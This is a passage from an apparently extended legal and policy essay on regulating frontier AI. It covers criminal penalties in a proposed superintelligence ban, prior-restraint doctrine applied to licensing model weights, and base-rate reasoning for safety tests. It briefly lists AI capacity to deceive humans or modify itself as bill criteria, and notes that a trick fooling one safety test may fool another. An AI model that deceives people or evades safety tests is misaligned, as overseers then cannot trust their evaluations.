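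Unaffiliated individuals may need more protection. According to The Standard, the pause would cover modifying or fine-tuning a system above the threshold as well as training one. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights anyone could download in 2024, took about 4 × 10^25 operations to train. If that description is right, a graduate student who adapted the model to translate medical records could be committing a serious crime, even though it had been public for years.

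The ban on superintelligence raises a problem of fair warning, because a developer could not be sure before training whether a model would qualify. The sponsors' summary of 3 September included systems that only match human performance. When they introduced the bill on 23 September, their press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, described a system that exceeds human performance across "most domains". The later wording is narrower, and so better for a criminal law, but it still leaves developers with that uncertainty.

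The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call. These include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Quarry's model clearly has the first. The other two are much broader. For example, a poker program that bluffs can deceive humans. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes self-modification as a warning sign for the department to watch for. A warning sign is a good reason to investigate a company, but it needs a much tighter definition before it can be part of a crime.

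In their summary, the sponsors justify the length of the sentences by comparing them with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison is only roughly accurate. Under the Atomic Energy Act, knowingly taking part in making an atomic weapon without authority carries at least 25 years. Wilfully running a nuclear reactor without a licence carries at most ten years, unless the person intends to harm the United States or help a foreign country. A separate federal law sets a maximum of 20 years for helping a foreign terrorist power's nuclear weapons programme.

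| Conduct | State of mind required | Prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Making an atomic weapon without authority | Knowing | 25 years to life |
| Running a reactor without a licence | Wilful | Up to 10 years |
| Breaking US export controls | Wilful | Up to 20 years |
| Breaking a suspension order under the FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Wilful | Up to 10 years |
| Breaking the Sanders and Casar bill (proposed) | Reckless, for those named by Tom's Guide | Up to 20 years |

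Harbour resembles the owner of an unlicensed reactor more than the maker of a bomb. Its model has peaceful uses and becomes dangerous if somebody mishandles it, whereas a bomb is made to destroy. The nuclear comparison therefore suggests a maximum of about ten years in prison for unlicensed training, and only for people who knew they were breaking the law. Longer terms would be easier to defend for someone who built a system to overthrow a government.

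Long prison sentences for unauthorised AI work are not entirely new, given the export-control penalties. If Commerce's letter of June 2026 was lawful, an Anthropic executive who wilfully ignored it could have faced up to 20 years. In January 2025, Senator Hawley proposed the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025), which would amend the federal criminal code to bar Americans from advancing AI capabilities within China. Under such a rule, guilt depends on where a person works and has little to do with how dangerous the model is.

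For companies, the bill provides a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes as legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. This would make sense for a company that existed mainly to evade the ban. For Harbour it would be extreme, because it would also harm employees and customers who had no part in the decision.

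### Fines as the alternative

A civil fine needs less justification than prison. The government usually has to meet only the ordinary civil standard of proof, and the company does not get a criminal record. On Duff's account, Harbour did wrong by refusing to submit to a common rule. A fine large enough to cancel its gains, and an order to stop training until inspectors had seen the model, would be a fairly good response to that wrong.

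A fine that is too low works as a price rather than a sanction, a weakness the law professor Robert Cooter described in *Prices and Sanctions* (1984). A price is what people pay for permission to do something, while a sanction is what they suffer for doing what the law forbids. The minimum fine in the U.S. Senate's S. 2938, $1 million a day, comes to $365 million a year, which could ruin a start-up but would be a modest fee for a company whose new model earned $10 billion. Tying the fine to turnover, as the EU does, or to the profit from the violation would fix this for rich companies.

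But no fine is large enough to deter developers with little money, for the same reason that Shavell found the threat of lawsuits too weak. A small group that published a dangerous model could go bankrupt, though the threat of prison would still deter its members. In a large company, shareholders bear a fine, while executives would have to serve their own prison sentences. Engineers who might go to prison also have a strong reason to refuse an instruction to ignore a test result, and they can give their managers that reason.

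The threat of prison can also make a company less safe. If executives are criminally liable only when they know a model is dangerous, they have a reason not to find out. Quarry's tests would be the main evidence against it, and a rival that ran no tests would be harder to convict. A law against reckless release therefore needs a separate duty to test, with penalties for skipping tests or destroying results. It should also treat a company that reports a bad result and holds the model back as having complied.

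Criminal penalties are easiest to defend when someone defies an order about a particular model. By then, officials have told the company what they fear and what it must stop doing, so its executives cannot plead ignorance. Under the FRONTIER Act, only people who wilfully break an order can go to prison. If inspectors told Harbour to stop and it kept training in secret, its executives could go to prison even under a fairly lenient law, provided they had first had a real chance to challenge the order. But Quarry's weights would be public before any official could send an order, so penalties for defiance would come too late. Recklessly releasing a model that nobody can recall therefore has to be punishable by prison even when no order has been issued.

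## Is a licence to release an AI model a prior restraint on speech?

American courts sometimes let the government punish a publication that it could not lawfully have stopped in advance. If releasing an AI model counts as speech, Congress might therefore find it easier to imprison Quarry's executives for publishing dangerous weights, which nobody could then recall, than to require the company to get permission first.

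Opponents of licensing often argue that the government may not control AI models because models are code and courts have ruled that code is speech. CounterPunch's *If the US Government Won't Respect Freedom of Speech* (2026) used this argument against the June order restricting Anthropic's models. The ruling it cites no longer has legal force, and a trained model is not much like code that a person has written. But some of what AI developers do is plainly speech, so a licence may be lawful for one part of their work and unlawful for another.

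### Why a ban in advance is worse than punishment afterwards

Modern American law on prior restraint begins with the U.S. Supreme Court's 1931 ruling in *Near v. Minnesota*. The *Saturday Press*, a Minneapolis newspaper, had attacked local officials. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Near v. Minnesota (1931)* recounts that the police chief stopped vendors from selling the paper, saying it was inciting riots, and that the county attorney then asked a court to shut it down. State law let judges suppress a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance. A publisher who resumed publishing risked punishment for contempt of court unless he convinced a judge that his accusations were true and his motives good.

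The justices struck down the law by five votes to four, according to Oregon State University's *Press Freedoms*. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that making a publisher satisfy a judge in this way was "of the essence of censorship". He quoted Blackstone and pointed out that officials the paper had wronged could still use the libel laws. He also allowed exceptions, so that in wartime, for example, the government could stop someone from publishing the sailing dates of troopships.

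Forty years later, the government asked the courts to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court refused by six votes to three. The majority agreed that the government had not met its heavy burden, but each justice wrote a separate opinion. Lawyers usually quote the test in Justice Potter Stewart's opinion, which only Justice Byron White joined. Stewart would have allowed a ban only if publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. White added that prosecutors might still be able to charge the newspapers after publication.

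The legal scholar Vincent Blasi defended this difference in "Toward a Theory of Prior Restraint" (1981). He argued that licences and court orders against publication are too easy to use, because blocking a publication takes less effort than convicting its publisher. He also argued that they require someone to judge the words before the public has read them and reacted, and that they treat controversial speech as an abnormally dangerous activity, when a free society should regard it as normal.

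Blasi's worry that prior restraints are too easy to use applies to AI licensing, since an official can block a release by doing nothing. His other reasons apply less well. Officials can learn something about what a model does by testing it before release, whereas nobody can test how readers will respond to a pamphlet. Some models may really be abnormally dangerous.

In "Rethinking Prior Restraint" (1983), John Calvin Jeffries challenged the usual view by arguing that a person under a court order knows exactly what he may not publish, while a vague criminal law can frighten many people into silence. He thought the doctrine distracts judges from asking whether the state may suppress the speech at all. But his doubts mainly concerned court orders, and he agreed that systems requiring everyone to clear material with officials deserve suspicion. His argument therefore gives little support to a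 licence if the licensed activity is speech, and more support to a narrow court order against one model.

Court orders also carry a practical danger, because someone who disobeys one usually cannot argue in their defence that it was unconstitutional, whereas someone charged under a criminal law can argue that the law is.

### What a lawful system of censorship requires

Even when a work is speech, American law allows some requirements to submit it in advance. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a Baltimore cinema owner had shown the film *Revenge at Daybreak* without first sending it to the state's film censors. The state admitted that it would have approved the film, but convicted him for not submitting it. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed his conviction because the procedure was too likely to suppress lawful films.

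The Court worried that a censor, whose job is to censor, may care less about free expression than a judge does. Maryland's highest court had overturned the censors in every reported case. The reports showed how long an appeal took in only one of them, where the first court ruling took four months and the final one six. An exhibitor with little money at stake in one film might give up.

The justices therefore set three requirements for a system in which people must submit films before showing them:

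- The censor must prove that the law does not protect the film, and must either issue a licence or go to court within a short, fixed time.
- Until a court decides, any ban may only keep things as they are, for the shortest period that allows a sound decision.
- The courts must reach a final decision promptly.

The Court pointed to a New York procedure against obscene books as a model. It required a hearing one day after the parties had set out their positions and a ruling within two days of the hearing. Justice William O. Douglas, joined by Justice Hugo Black, thought that no censorship could be lawful, however quick the process. The majority's view is the law, so the state may sometimes require people to get permission before they speak.

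The Court has since relaxed these requirements for some licences. The leading opinion in *FW/PBS v. City of Dallas* (1990), on licences for sex shops and similar businesses, held that the city had to decide promptly and allow prompt review, but did not have to go to court itself. It reasoned that city officials were not judging particular films, and that a business whose survival depended on a licence had good reason to sue. An AI developer with billions of dollars at stake has an even stronger reason to sue. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court held that permits for large events in public parks did not need *Freedman*'s safeguards, because officials were not judging what anyone would say.

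Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, apply these cases to AI. They distinguish what they call classic prior restraints, which forbid a publication outright, from administrative ones, which require a licence. They expect courts to presume that a classic restraint is unconstitutional, but to accept an AI licensing scheme with clear standards, prompt decisions, court review and a burden on the government to justify refusal. Mark, a fellow at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, did most of the work, and the paper's publisher calls it a starting point. In the abstract of a revised version, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, Mark (2025) also concludes that the government could still regulate AI if the Constitution protected algorithms or outputs.

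### The hydrogen bomb article

The closest precedent for restraining dangerous technical knowledge is a 1979 case about a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, wanted to show that the secrecy around nuclear weapons protected officials from debate more than it protected the public. He worked out the bomb's basic design from published sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants. *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to print his article under the title "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It".

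The Department of Energy saw a draft, and the government asked a federal court to stop publication. It relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which defines all information on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons as "Restricted Data" unless the government has released it. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because it is restricted as soon as it exists, even if a private citizen works it out. The Act also lets the government seek a court order against someone about to disclose it.

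In March 1979 Judge Robert Warren issued the order. He did not believe the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because only a country with large resources could build a hydrogen bomb, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country build one faster. He distinguished the case from that of the Pentagon Papers, which were about past events and which no statute authorised the government to ban. He also reasoned that wrongly stopping the magazine would badly damage the freedom of the press, but that wrongly letting it publish might contribute to a nuclear war, in which people would lose their lives and with them the right to publish.

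The magazine appealed. In September, while the appeal was pending, the *Press Connection*, a Madison newspaper, printed a letter by the amateur researcher Charles Hansen that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article that November, about eight months after the judge had stopped it. No appeals court ever ruled on the order or on whether the born-secret rule is constitutional.

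Supporters of AI restraint can cite *The Progressive*, but it is one trial judge's decision and binds no other court. Mark and Scher add that the government in that case could point to the destruction nuclear weapons had already caused, whereas no AI system has caused anything comparable. They find no clear precedent for banning speech because of a speculative risk, even a risk of extinction.

The article also shows how hard it is to keep an idea secret once several people can work it out for themselves. Classifying AI research could run into the same problem, since a rival laboratory may reach the same result within months. The problem is smaller for weights, because a researcher cannot reconstruct a frontier model's weights from published material. A rule that stopped one company from publishing its weights could therefore keep them out of circulation for longer, unless somebody stole them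 or trained a comparable model.

### The cases on software

In the 1990s the American government treated strong encryption as a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code, the text programmers write and read, of his encryption program Snuffle. According to SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before* (2026), the rules required him to register as an arms dealer and get a licence first.

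He sued, and a federal district court held that source code is speech. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed with him on narrower grounds. It held that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations, but declined to extend the ruling to object code, the ones and zeros that a machine runs. It also found that the licensing rules gave officials too much discretion and lacked *Freedman*'s safeguards. The full court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. The government loosened its rules, and the lawsuit ended a few years later without a final appeals ruling. *Bernstein*'s appeals opinion is therefore not binding anywhere, although other judges have borrowed from its reasoning.

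*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is binding on federal courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it told the lower court to consider the code's practical function when judging the government's reasons for restricting it.

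In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), film companies sued a magazine for posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The Second Circuit accepted that the program was speech but upheld an order forbidding the magazine to post it, because the order targeted what the program did rather than any idea it expressed. The decision binds federal courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont. It is probably the most useful of these precedents for the government, because the court allowed a ban on posting code even though it treated the code as speech.

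The government has also fared well in court when it warned that software or technical data might endanger national security. Defense Distributed, a Texas group, put files for 3D-printing a pistol online in 2013, and the State Department told it to take them down. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit refused to block the government's rules while the lawsuit went on. It reasoned that it could not undo the harm if it wrongly allowed the files online, whereas the group's loss would be temporary. One judge dissented, relying partly on *Corley*. The court did not decide whether the files were speech, and the government settled in 2018 before the case produced a ruling on that question.

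In *Stagg v. Department of State* (2016), a New York law firm feared it would need a licence to give talks that combined technical information already public. A trial judge refused to suspend the licensing rules during the case, and the Second Circuit agreed, because suspending them could harm national security. A refusal to suspend a rule does not mean the rule is constitutional, but it can keep a speaker silent for years.

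Two lessons carry over to AI. Judges consider what software does as well as what it expresses, and they hesitate to allow its release while a case is pending if the release could not be reversed. It does not follow from either lesson that code is always speech. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, concludes that *Bernstein* showed only that something can be both code and speech. He quotes the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who observed that a padlock is an excellent way to explain how padlocks work and that robbing a bank is an instructive way to teach bank robbery. If a thing counted as speech because it could teach people about itself, the First Amendment would cover everything.

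### Conduct that also carries a message

David O'Brien burned his draft card outside a Boston courthouse in 1966 to protest against the Vietnam War. FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, uses his case to explain how courts treat conduct that also expresses a view. In *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the Supreme Court held that the government may regulate such conduct if the rule is within its constitutional power, serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and restricts speech no more than that interest requires. O'Brien lost because the government punished him for destroying the card, whatever he meant by it. Gregory Lee Johnson, who burned an American flag in 1984, won his case because Texas had prosecuted him for the message he expressed.

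FIRE applies this to AI systems that act as well as talk, and concludes that how independently a system acts does not settle whether its task is expressive. Someone might ask a system which argument would persuade a senator, then ask it to write the letter, send it, and finally handle the whole campaign alone. The system gains more freedom at each step, but its task is always political speech. Someone else might ask for a scenic route to Philadelphia, then for directions, and then ask the system to drive the car. The system is then operating a vehicle, so a speed limit on it does not restrict speech, even though the car exchanges messages with maps and sensors as it drives.

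By the same reasoning, a licensing rule that a model must not be able to break into computer networks concerns what the model does, while a rule that it must not criticise the president concerns what it says and would almost certainly be unconstitutional. Many real rules fall between these. A safety test for a chatbot usually consists of asking it questions and reading its answers, so a developer can argue that the examiner is grading speech. Mark and Scher reply that the examiner wants to prevent dangerous conduct, and contrast this with DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that changes the subject when users ask about the Tiananmen Square protests.

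Mark and Scher also acknowledge, as an objection to their own view, that safety training can unintentionally shift a model's political leanings or general character, so a compulsory safety test might change what models say about unrelated matters. That would be an incidental burden on speech under *O'Brien*. It justifies checking approved models for political side effects, but not abandoning tests for dangerous abilities.

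### Five things a licence might restrict

A research paper explaining a new training method is speech, and requiring its author to get official permission to publish it would be a classic prior restraint. The State Department had refused Bernstein permission for his academic paper as well as his program, and the trial court held that unconstitutional. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat a system for classifying AI research the same way, so the government would probably have to show something close to the immediate, irreparable damage that Stewart described. Evidence that a particular paper would help someone build a weapon might be enough, but a general fear that research speeds up AI would not.

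Training code is probably in much the same position as Bernstein's program. Engineers write it in ordinary programming languages, publish it and argue about it. A rule against publishing it would face serious First Amendment objections, although a company that keeps its code secret is hardly trying to communicate it.

Running a training program on thousands of chips looks much more like conduct. A law that required a company to secure its computers or wait for an inspector would restrict the making of a model. Mark and Scher compare a model to a skyscraper. The architect may want to express something, but the builder must still install fire exits.

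A developer can reply that the state may not restrict speech by restricting the materials used to produce it. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. If training is to a chatbot what ink is to a newspaper, a tax or ban aimed only at chatbots would be suspect. A threshold based on computation is less vulnerable to this objection because it applies equally to a model that writes essays and one that designs proteins.

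The total pause in the Sanders and Casar bill is more vulnerable to a prior-restraint challenge than a licence would be. Mark and Scher warn that, if the First Amendment protects AI at all, outright moratoriums come close to being classic prior restraints. *Freedman*'s safeguards could not make a pause lawful, because there would be no application for officials to decide quickly. The government would have to argue, probably correctly, that training is not speech.

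Licence conditions on what a company teaches its model are riskier still. Some developers publish documents describing the values they want a model to have. Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, regards these documents as the most effective place to influence a model's behaviour, and argues that regulating their contents raises First Amendment problems. An agency that made a licence depend on rewriting such a document would be telling a company which values to express.

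**Published weights.** Rozenshtein argues that releasing weights is generally not speech. Source code is written partly for people to read, but weights are billions of numbers that even an expert cannot understand without running the model or using sophisticated analysis. They work mainly as instructions to a machine, like the object code that the Ninth Circuit left out of its ruling. Mark and Scher agree. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes the same view and defends a bill that would restrict the release of weights only when the developer could not certify that the model was reasonably safe from helping to cause mass casualties.

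A ban on model weights could restrict speech even though nobody can read them. Nobody can read the grooves of a vinyl record either, yet a ban on pressing records would restrict music. Rozenshtein similarly says that the government could not ban a video game just because players cannot read its machine code. A ban on weights might therefore violate users' rights if it kept them from using the model. His answer to this objection is that most people use models through a company's servers and don't need the weights.

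This reply works for someone who wants help with a letter, but less well for a researcher who has to open up a model to study it, or for a user who does not want a company to see or filter what he writes. CDT (2024), a digital-rights group, told the Commerce Department that the government might have to tailor any restrictions on open models to satisfy the First Amendment. A rule that covers only models with proven dangerous abilities would leave researchers and private users many others to work with, which is a good reason to keep it narrow.

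Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but would still build First Amendment protections into any licensing system for them. Mark and Scher give lawmakers similar advice because they worry that a court might strike down a law after officials have come to depend on it. But if these protections require officials to go to court within days whenever they doubt a model, officials may approve some models that they have not had time to test properly. This would happen less often if the time limit began only after the developer had handed over the model and its test results.

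When a company runs a model on its own servers, the dispute concerns a service. An order to take the service offline for everyone because the model can break into banks' computer systems resembles an order to close an unsafe building where people also hold meetings.

Government approval of individual customers is more troubling. In June 2026, according to SAN, the White House asked OpenAI to release its GPT-5.6 model to a small group first, with the government "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI agreed, though no law required it to. But an official who decides who may use a tool for writing and research, without published standards or a deadline, has much of the power that *Near* and *Freedman* were meant to limit. The official could refuse access to a newspaper that had embarrassed the government and cite security as the reason.

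The strongest claims concern the text that models produce. Barthold's *AI and the First Amendment* (2026) argues that this text is speech, not conduct, and that people are better off under that rule than if the government decides what an AI may tell them. *LLMs and SCOTUS*, in the newsletter Bet On It, goes further, arguing that if a model's output is speech, the government has no more right to regulate AI than to regulate the *New York Times*, and nearly all AI regulation is unlawful.

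The conclusion does not follow, as a reader of the newsletter pointed out. Rules on testing, data protection or security apply to what a company does, even if its product is words, just as fire regulations apply to a newspaper.

The answer also depends on whose speech is at stake. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect people who use a model as a tool, much as they protect a painter with a brush, but not to give the model rights of its own. Companies have speech rights because they are associations of people, which a model is not. Listeners also have rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required Americans to request foreign communist propaganda in writing before the post office would deliver it. By the same reasoning, a reader may have a right to receive a model's answers even if the model has no speech rights.

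A licence that forbids a model to explain how to make a nerve agent restricts content, as Mark and Scher concede. The government would then have to pass strict scrutiny by proving that the rule serves a compelling interest and is narrowly drawn to serve it. Mark and Scher rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Court let Congress stop a group from teaching peaceful dispute resolution to two designated terrorist organisations, without proof that either was about to attack. The case shows that judges sometimes accept a distant danger as a reason to restrict speech. But that law covered help given to named organisations, and the Court stressed that people remained free to speak independently. A developer who offers a model to the whole public is not working with any terrorist group, so *Holder* is weaker support than Mark and Scher suggest. The government's best argument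 is that step-by-step instructions for a mass-casualty weapon have little value to public debate and that a narrow rule against them would leave almost all other speech alone.

### Outside the United States

Most other legal systems balance the interests case by case. The European Convention on Human Rights lets states license broadcasters and cinemas. In 1991 the European Court of Human Rights held that prior restraints are not always unlawful but need the most careful scrutiny. The case concerned British court orders that stopped newspapers from printing material from *Spycatcher*, a former intelligence officer's memoirs. The Court accepted the ban for the period before the book was published in the United States, but not afterwards, because the secrets were then public. Some systems are stricter on paper. Germany's constitution bans censorship outright. The American Convention on Human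 Rights, which many Latin American countries have joined, also bans it, with an exception to protect children. If the European Commission ordered a developer to withdraw a model, the developer could still argue that the order was disproportionate, but would not start with as strong a presumption in his favour as an American publisher.

### Is speech the right objection?

Developers who object to licensing often seem to care about something other than speech. Legion, the software company that sued over the June order, complained mainly that the order kept its engineers from building their product. It told the court that it had lost the tool "at the center of its development" and could not recover the lost time, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*.

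American law gives very little weight to a general claim to economic liberty. When Hughes wrote *Near* in 1931, he listed freedom of the press alongside limits on the state's power to fix prices and wages, because the Court then protected business from regulation too. Within about a decade, the Court gave up most of its protection for business but kept its protection for the press. Today a law that restrains business usually survives if it has some reasonable connection to a legitimate purpose, so Mark and Scher see little risk that an economic liberty claim would defeat an AI law. Bet On It makes the same point with a 1942 case in which the Court let the federal government limit the wheat a farmer grew for his own animals. Anyone who wants a court to stop AI licensing therefore has good reason to argue that building a model is a form of speech.

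Treating a licence to release an AI model as a prior restraint on speech gives odd results. Suppose the government requires approval for two models trained with the same computing power, one to write stories and the other to control chemical plants. Both companies' engineers lose the same freedom, but only the first company has a plausible speech claim. Under this approach, a court also considers danger only after deciding that speech is involved. It may then require more proof before officials can stop a chatbot that explains how to poison a city than before they can stop a harmless program that sorts parcels.

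The liberty to build is worth defending in its own right. People learn and earn their living by making things, and others benefit from the results, so anyone who wants to stop them should have to give a reason. But this liberty has never included a right to build regardless of the danger to the neighbours, so a serious risk can outweigh it more easily than it can outweigh the freedom to publish a political opinion. A developer who argues this way gives up the protection of *Near* and *Freedman*, but describes more accurately what a licensing requirement takes from him.

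Free speech is still the right objection to some licences. The fight over encryption was partly about privacy and the freedom to write software, but it was also about speech, because Bernstein wanted to teach his method to other people and the government required a licence for his paper. If an agency approved models based on their politics, withheld research because it was embarrassing, or let only friendly organisations use the best systems, it would be doing what the old press licensers did. A developer who only wants to sell a powerful model without waiting for a safety test has a different complaint, and the fact that the model produces words does not make the test less reasonable.

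## How strong must the evidence of danger be before the state may intervene?

A safety test can justify holding back a model only if a bad result is decent evidence that the model is dangerous. Psychiatrists have long had to predict which patients will hurt somebody, and a 1966 court ruling gave researchers a rare chance to check how often such predictions come true.

### The Baxstrom patients

Johnnie Baxstrom was serving a prison sentence in New York when doctors declared him mentally ill and the state moved him to a secure hospital for prisoners. When his sentence ended in 1961, the state kept him there without the safeguards it gave other people facing commitment. In *Baxstrom v. Herold* (1966), the U.S. Supreme Court held that this denied him equal protection of the law. New York then had to move 967 patients from maximum-security hospitals to ordinary mental hospitals. The sociologist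 Henry Steadman recalled in *From Dangerousness to Risk Assessment of Community Violence* (2000) that two psychiatrists had certified each of them as mentally ill and dangerous.

These patients had spent an average of 14 years in prisons and hospitals for the criminally insane. Steadman and Joseph Cocozza followed them for four and a half years. Steadman's *Employing Psychiatric Predictions of Dangerous Behavior* reports that only 24 went back to a secure hospital and only 20 percent assaulted anyone during the follow-up, even counting attacks that caused no injury. The psychiatrists had therefore been wrong about four out of five patients.

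These figures may slightly overstate the psychiatrists' errors, because the patients were middle-aged by 1966 and many stayed in hospital, where staff could calm or separate them. Some might have been violent if freed years earlier. But the state had been holding about 770 people under maximum security who then assaulted nobody for more than four years.

The researchers also looked for facts that could have identified the violent patients. Of 98 patients they studied who eventually returned to the community, 14 committed a violent act. Eleven of the 14 were under 50 and had a serious criminal record, but the same was true of 25 patients who harmed nobody. Predicting that all 98 would be harmless would have produced 14 errors, while relying on age and criminal record would have produced 28, with three violent patients missed and 25 others wrongly suspected.

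Another study covered defendants whom New York courts had found unfit to stand trial. Psychiatrists had judged some dangerous and others not. After their release, police arrested 14 percent of those judged dangerous and 16 percent of the others for a violent crime.

Steadman explained why nobody had noticed how poor psychiatrists' predictions of violence were. Nobody can see how a detained patient would have behaved outside, and few released patients are violent whatever the psychiatrists said about them, so the psychiatrists rarely looked wrong. When one of their defenders asked who could do better, Steadman replied that they had to be accurate enough to justify detention, and that beating other poor predictors was not sufficient. AI regulators will face the same question, and it will not be enough for them to say that courts and companies would guess worse.

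Predictions of violence have improved since then, though not enormously. The psychologist John Monahan concluded in 1981 that clinicians were right in at most one in three predictions of violence over several years. In a later American study of 939 psychiatric patients, 45 percent of the group identified as high-risk were violent within 20 weeks, compared with 5 percent of the low-risk group. The researchers placed more than a quarter of the patients in neither group.

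*Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 studies of 36 tools for predicting what patients would do after leaving secure hospitals. Researchers often score such tools by how reliably they rank a violent person above a non-violent one, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect ranking. The four tools with enough good studies to combine scored between 0.64 and 0.72 for violent reoffending. In the nine studies that reported it, between 30 and 74 percent of the people whom a tool flagged went on to offend violently. The reviewers rated all but one of the 50 studies as having a high risk of bias, so even these modest results may overstate the tools' accuracy.

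### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose developers submit 100 models for approval and one is dangerous. The regulator's test catches 90 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 percent of safe ones. On average, it will flag 0.9 dangerous models and 9.9 safe ones. Only about 1 in 12 flagged models is dangerous, even though the test is right 90 percent of the time for both kinds.

The result depends on how common dangerous models are and how often the test raises a false alarm. In every row of the table, the test catches 90 percent of dangerous models.

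| Dangerous models per 100 | Safe models wrongly flagged | Models flagged per 100 | Chance that a flagged model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 18 | 1 in 2 |
| 1 | 10% | 10.8 | 1 in 12 |
| 1 | 1% | 1.9 | About 1 in 2 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 10.1 | 1 in 112 |

Catching the last 10 percent of dangerous models would raise the chance that a flagged model is dangerous only from 1 in 12 to 1 in 11. Wrongly flagging fewer safe models helps far more. One way to do that is to give flagged models a second, slower test. If that test is equally accurate and its mistakes are independent of the first test's, 45 percent of the models that both tests flag will be dangerous. But the regulator will then miss about a fifth of the dangerous models instead of a tenth. The mistakes may not be independent either, because a trick that fools one test may fool the other.

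A test with many false alarms can still be informative. A flag raises the chance that the model is dangerous from 1 in 100 to 1 in 12, and a pass lowers it to about 1 in 900. For this reason, Steadman welcomed his field's shift from asking whether a patient was dangerous to asking how high the risk was and under what conditions. A doctor may say that a patient is low-risk if he stays sober and high-risk if he does not. An examiner could likewise report that a model is fairly safe without internet access but not with it, and officials could then restrict only that access.

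The weakest figure in the example is the 1 in 100, since nobody knows how many frontier models are capable of causing a catastrophe.

### What to do with a flagged model

In *Dangerousness Decisions* (1995), the psychiatrist Douglas Mossman compared predicting violence to setting an airport metal detector. If it is too sensitive, it reacts to dental fillings, and if it is not sensitive enough, it misses a small knife. Where to set it depends on how bad each mistake is. He imagined a test of 2,200 patients, 200 of whom would become violent. A strict cut-off would catch 100 of the violent patients and wrongly flag 46 others. A loose one would catch 195 and wrongly flag 1,000.

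Mossman recommended putting a value on every kind of right and wrong decision, then choosing the cut-off with the best expected result. Adapting Blackstone, Monahan had earlier suggested that it may be better for ten harmless people to spend three days in hospital than for one violent person to go free and kill. But people disagree widely about such values. When Mossman and a colleague surveyed university students, 28 percent said they would rather face a man attacking them with a knife than spend three days in hospital against their will.

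Among the 100 models, holding back every flagged one would delay 9.9 safe models and stop 0.9 dangerous ones, on average. This is worth doing if the disaster would cost more than 11 times as much as one needless delay. If a delay costs $100 million, the disaster would have to cost more than $1.1 billion.

But when the disaster is very large, the same calculation makes the test irrelevant. About 1 in 890 of the models that pass is still dangerous, so if the disaster would cost more than about 890 times as much as a delay, or $89 billion in this example, the official should hold back those models too. Extinction would cost far more than that. An official who believes the 1 in 100 figure and counts only expected costs would therefore hold back every model, whatever its test result. This is a good reason to distrust a calculation that depends so heavily on a guess, but not to ignore the danger.

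Meyerson takes a rights-based view in *Risks, Rights, Statistics and Compulsory Measures*, arguing that, as a question of political morality, avoiding mistaken restrictions of liberty matters more than avoiding mistaken failures to restrict it. Criminal law has traditionally taken this view, which Uhl (2023), in *To Convict an Innocent or to Let a Guilty Person go Free*, traces to Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Read literally, the maxim requires about 91 percent certainty before a conviction. A flagged model has about an 8 percent chance of being dangerous, so holding back every flagged model would restrain 11 safe ones for each dangerous one. No defender of this view could accept that ratio if the models were people and the restraint were prison.

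The view requires less evidence for restricting a model than for detaining a person, because a company that waits three months for permission loses much less than a prisoner does. If other people have a right not to face serious risks without good reason, releasing a model with a 1 in 12 chance of causing a disaster may infringe that right even if the model turns out to be safe.

"Strong evidence" can mean two things. An official might need strong evidence that a model will cause a disaster, or strong evidence that there is a substantial risk that it will. A 1 in 12 chance could meet only the second requirement. It could do so even under the clear and convincing standard that American courts require for detention, if the official had reliable figures for the test's accuracy and for how common dangerous models are. The FRONTIER Act would take the second approach by requiring the Secretary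 of Commerce to have "adequate evidence" of a foreseeable and material risk. A demanding standard of proof protects a developer from careless findings, but it does not determine how large a risk the public should have to accept.

### Versions of the precautionary principle

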